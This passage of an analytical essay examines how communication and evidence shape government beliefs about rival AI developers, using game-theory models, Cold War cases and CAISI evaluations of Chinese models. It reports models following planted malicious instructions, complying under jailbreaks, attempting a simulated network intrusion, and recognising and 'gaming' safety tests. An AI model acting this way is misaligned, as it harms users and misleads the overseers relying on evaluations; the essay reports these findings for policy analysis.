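| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083, the same as with silence |

Talk therefore helps a lot when interests nearly match and not at all when they are far enough apart. The government also learns more from bad news than from good news. An admission that a model is "poor" narrows the possible range to 0.133, while a report that it is "good" leaves more than half the scale possible.

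The table gives the best outcome that talk can achieve. A worse outcome is also possible, in which officials ignore whatever the company says and the company has no reason to say anything useful. In practice, though, lying usually carries some risk. Developers meet the same officials repeatedly, and the EU can fine a company for a misleading answer, so real statements may convey more information than the model predicts. Officials also seldom know b, and some will distrust an honest company because they overestimate b.

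### Evidence and silence

In a second family of models, a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie, because the listener can verify whatever the speaker discloses. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this approach to separate work in 1981 by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, whose result is much more encouraging for regulators.

Suppose the developer has a test result that proves its model's safety score, and the government knows that it has one. If no developer published, the government would assume the average score, 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 would gain by publishing. The government would then infer that the developers still withholding results scored below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, so those above 0.25 would publish too. This continues until only a developer with the worst possible score has nothing to gain from publishing. Withholding a result therefore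 looks bad, however far apart the interests of the developer and the government are.

Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in 1985 why companies can often stay silent. When investors do not know whether a manager has any information to disclose, a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

If a government cannot tell whether a developer has run a test, the developer can hide a bad result by staying silent. When there is a 50% chance that a result exists, a developer that has one will publish it only if the score is above 0.414. The government's estimate for a silent developer is also 0.414, because some silent developers have bad results and others have not run the test. If the chance that a result exists rises to 90%, the developer can hide only scores below 0.24. At 99%, it can hide only those below 0.09.

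China's AI industry resembles Dye's case. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results available by launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models, though the companies may have tested them privately. An American official can't tell which of the 813 did badly in unpublished tests. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers, so its count does not establish how much worse the Chinese companies are.

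A company can also mislead by choosing which true results to publish, making itself appear closer to the frontier than it is. NIST found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro did worse on several benchmarks that the company's own report did not include. This does not prove that DeepSeek hid bad results, because it could not have run one of those benchmarks, PortBench, which CAISI keeps private.

Sometimes evidence of risk exists, but outsiders such as foreign governments can't tell which model it applies to. CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, assessed 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and rated nine of them medium risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT has found high risks in its tests but anonymised most of the results.

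Dye's argument suggests an easy remedy. Governments can disclose that evidence exists, even if the evidence itself has to stay secret. The European Code does this by requiring a Model Report by a fixed date, so a missing report counts against the company. Britain, by contrast, refuses to say which models AISI has tested, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model failed or was never submitted.

### Reasons to mislead and reasons not to listen

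Rival governments face the same problem with higher stakes. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon asked why two states ever go to war when both could avoid the losses of war by agreeing to its likely outcome in advance. Part of his answer was that each side has an incentive to misrepresent what it knows about its own strength and resolve.

Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, each would lose 10 by fighting a war over it, win or lose, and country A has a 60% chance of winning. A expects 50 from a war and B expects 30, so both would prefer any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70. But if B thinks A has only a 30% chance, B expects 60 from a war and will offer at most 40. A then does better by fighting. A could announce its true strength, but a weak A would claim the same strength. If A's advantage comes from a secret weapon, it could show B the weapon, but B might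 then find a defence against it.

The last difficulty is acute for AI. A government could prove that its model is good at hacking by listing the software flaws the model has found, but the rival would then promptly repair them. A government that wants its rival to slow down has a strong reason to exaggerate how carefully its own companies test. Fearon thought states could sometimes overcome this difficulty by taking actions that a bluffing state would be unwilling to take. Letting foreign inspectors into a data centre might be one such action.

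Robert Jervis showed in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that even honest information may fail to correct misjudgements, because leaders interpret it to fit what they already believe. An official who thinks a rival is hostile can read a concession as weakness or a trick. This is partly reasonable, since most reports are ambiguous and someone who abandoned a well-supported belief at every odd report would often be wrong. Jervis also found that leaders tend to see another government's behaviour as more planned and coordinated than it is. This makes it harder for them to accept, for example, that an AI agent broke into a hospital by accident.

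To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an investigator in Beijing is 90% sure that the United States attacked the Wuhan hospital on purpose, and then Washington says it was an accident. An innocent government would send that message 95% of the time, and a guilty one perhaps 80% of the time. The message should lower the investigator's confidence only to 88%.

Suppose the Americans send the agent's full record, including the harmless task that the developer had set it, and such a record is 20 times as likely to exist after an accident as after an attack. An investigator who was 90% sure that the break-in was an attack should drop to 31%. One who began at 99% would still be 83% sure and might reasonably keep treating it as an attack. Evidence works much better than talk, but its effect depends on how suspicious the recipient already was, which is a good reason to build up contact before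 an incident.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that a more accurate belief may not be better. It models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

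A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If µ is small, a team can easily make up for lower capability by skipping precautions.

Armstrong and his colleagues solved the game for teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to two teams.

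| Risk of disaster | No capability known | Each knows its own | Both known to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (e = 1, µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity, precautions costly (e = 0.5, µ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Finding out that a rival is far behind makes the high-enmity race safer, but finding out that it is close makes the race much more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability sets its safety at half that capability, so a very dangerous winner emerges only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety equal to its lead. It takes full precautions with a lead of 1, but with a lead of 0.2 it accepts an 80% chance of disaster, even if both teams are strong.

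Complete ignorance is safest in both rows, but governments cannot choose it because they will always learn something about their own companies. They can realistically choose only between the other two columns, and the second row shows that sharing can reduce the risk when enmity is lower.

Contact can also reduce enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust for this purpose and warn that secrecy gets in the way. Their formulas allow a rough comparison for the high-enmity race, where the risk is 33% before the two teams talk. If each team then learns the other's capability but enmity stays at 1, the risk rises. If contact also reduces enmity to below about 0.76, the risk falls below 33%, and if it halves enmity, the risk falls to 23%.

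The model simplifies by assuming that the team with the higher score always wins, that teams cannot make agreements, and that nobody can observe anyone else's precautions. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the first assumption by letting luck affect who wins. Luck matters less as a parameter m, called decisiveness, rises. A team with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and 98% if m is 20.

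This largely reverses the earlier warning. In the plotted case, with enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information if m is below 6 and more dangerous if m is above 6. When m is low, luck plays a large part and skipping precautions adds little to the chance of winning, so a leader that sees a rival close behind has less reason to skip them.

It is unclear whether AI is a decisive race in this sense. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, as most new frontier models are. But no developer has yet turned a lead of a few months into a permanent one. The paper's historical examples are also illustrations chosen to fit its model. The United States learned from the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 that it was slightly behind, and hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. South Africa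 built six nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race, because its rivals did not know how far behind they were.

Rivals can use contact to make agreements as well as to exchange information. *The IAEA Solution* describes a race in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees in return not to pursue one kind of technology. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing and reduce the risk, but the two sides have to talk to arrange it.

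These race models all concern knowledge of how capable a rival is. They give a reason to leave out of an incident notice anything that reveals how good the next model will be, but no reason to withhold news of an escaped agent or a list of stolen passwords.

### Able Archer, 1983

In November 1983 NATO ran Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons in a war with the Soviet Union. Tensions were already high. President Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" that March, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September, killing 269 people, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. Soviet intelligence had been searching since 1981 for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, and an exercise would have been a natural cover for such an attack.

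Soviet forces took unusual steps during the exercise, including raising the readiness of nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, reported that Moscow had sent its foreign stations an urgent message about an alert at American bases. Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the Soviet activity and advised against responding in kind. The exercise ended on November 11 without incident.

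Analysts and historians disagree about how close this came to disaster. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent war. In 1990 a presidential advisory board disagreed, and wrote that the United States might have inadvertently put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that the war scare is largely a myth and that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack. There is decent evidence of alarm in parts of the Soviet military and intelligence services, but little evidence that the leadership came close to striking first. Many of the Soviet records that could settle the question are still closed.

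Even on the alarming account, the main problem was not the lack of a channel. The hotline between Washington and Moscow had worked for 20 years, and both embassies were open. Soviet leaders did not use the hotline to ask about the exercise, and the Americans hadn't recognised the Soviet fear, so they did not use it to reassure them. A denial would have been weak evidence anyway, since a government planning a surprise attack would have denied it too.

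The Soviet search for warnings had another flaw. According to Gordievsky, KGB officers abroad reported alarming signs that they did not believe themselves, because Moscow had asked for them. Officers who lived in London and read its newspapers had plenty of contact with the West, but their doubts did not reach Moscow.

The West's misjudgement was the one that got corrected. Many American officials had dismissed Soviet talk of war as propaganda, which was a fair response to public statements from an interested party. Gordievsky's secret reports carried more weight because Moscow had not meant anyone in the West to read them. Reagan took a more conciliatory tone from January 1984, though he had other reasons, including an election. In 1986 European states, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed in Stockholm to give notice of large military exercises and to allow foreign inspections.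 Generals worried about an exercise would then know about it in advance and could check that it matched the notice.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he hoped that the United States would give up the race and accept Soviet demands. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the United States sped up its programme. By 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four.

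The two governments were in regular contact. Khrushchev toured the United States in September 1959 and stayed with President Eisenhower at Camp David. He met President Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961. More conversation gave Khrushchev more chances to bluff, and he had no reason to correct a belief he was trying to create. The Air Force had its own bias, because a large Soviet arsenal was an argument for buying American missiles. The Army and Navy, which would have had to compete for the money, made much lower estimates.

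Photographs corrected the mistake without Khrushchev having to agree to anything or answer any questions. American spy planes had found few missile sites, but they had covered only part of the Soviet Union, which shot one down in May 1960. That August the United States first recovered film from a spy satellite, and the satellites soon photographed most of the places where missiles could be. In September 1961 American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25.

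Correcting the false belief did less good than one might expect. The United States kept building missiles and had more than 1,000 by 1965. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, announced publicly that American forces were far stronger than Soviet forces, which showed Khrushchev that his bluff had failed. Historians commonly say Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the following year partly to redress the balance, so the correction probably contributed to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

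### Testing Chinese models without asking China

CAISI can correct some American beliefs about Chinese AI in much the same way, because it can test a released model without a channel to Beijing. The 2025 AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results.

The first evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and produced two figures that DeepSeek had little reason to announce. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them. With a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

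Small choices in a test, such as its language, can change what officials believe about a model. When CAISI measured how often Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points, the model's answers matched about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English. Testing only in English would have made the model seem relatively uncensored.

The most recent of these tests was also the fastest. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and the British and American institutes published a joint report a week later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it finished every step in one of its ten attempts, so it can sometimes break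 into a small, weakly defended network by itself.

The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how the model was then hosted, and K3's overall hacking score is based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Cooperation from Moonshot might have let them run more tests, which would have improved the evidence even where contact was not essential. In November the Associated Press still described a halt in the American centre's publications, but the report came out after June, so the halt cannot have covered everything at first.

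CAISI's tests have weaknesses that satellite photographs of missile sites did not. Its combined scores depend on which tasks it picks. China appears to be falling further behind on CAISI's trend lines, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites an independent index on which the gap has stayed roughly constant. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, introduced the first DeepSeek report by saying that "American AI dominates". A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that his department had wanted that answer, and would be equally sceptical of the findings on security.

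Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone within months from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models may differ from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations miss.

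The largest gap is that CAISI tests only models that a Chinese company has decided to release, whereas a satellite could photograph a missile site that the Soviet Union wanted to hide. If Beijing told its developers to keep their best models private, most of this evidence would disappear. Chinese officials already have this problem with restricted American models such as Mythos 5, which they cannot legally obtain, and must rely on American statements or on spies.

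It is also uncertain what American officials will do with an accurate figure. They might decide that their companies have time for thorough testing if the lead is eight months, but not if it is four. By the reasoning of the race models, CAISI's tests make the world safer if the gap is wide and could make it more dangerous if the gap is narrow.

### Which mistakes contact can correct

Contact is most useful for correcting mistakes about who caused an event. After an accident, the victim and the developer usually each hold part of the record, and neither can quickly work out the cause alone. OpenAI and Hugging Face had little to gain from misleading each other about stolen credentials, so b was close to zero and simply asking was enough. The claim holds in full in such cases, because each day without contact the wrong party stays under suspicion and the weakness stays unfixed. Two hostile governments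 would need to send the logs with their answers, since neither would take the other's word.

Contact alone can also clear up what someone meant. If a Chinese official takes "AI safety incident" to mean an attack, one phone call may correct the misunderstanding, provided the American on the call does not benefit from it.

Correcting mistakes about capability requires evidence. Talking does little to correct them and can make them worse, as Khrushchev's boasts did. A government can collect evidence on a released model itself, but for an unreleased one it needs the developer's permission or a law, and contact is valuable because it leads to access. If a developer breaks off talks with an evaluator, the evaluator can no longer test its unreleased models and has to rely on whatever the company chooses to publish.

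Mistakes about intentions can survive both. A government may sincerely promise to make its companies test their models, then change its mind after an election. Fearon counted this inability to bind one's future self as a separate cause of war, which can operate even when nobody is misinformed. The Pentagon's worry about future versions of Claude was of this kind, since no test of the current version could resolve it. A suspicious government can often get only partial evidence that a rival will keep its promise, such as a law that would be hard to repeal or inspectors who return every few months. These make a broken promise easier to notice.

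Some accusations persist because they are useful to the people who make them, as the Pentagon's charges against Anthropic may have been. Better information can still help a judge, a legislator or an ally decide whether to believe such a charge, but only if someone publishes that information.
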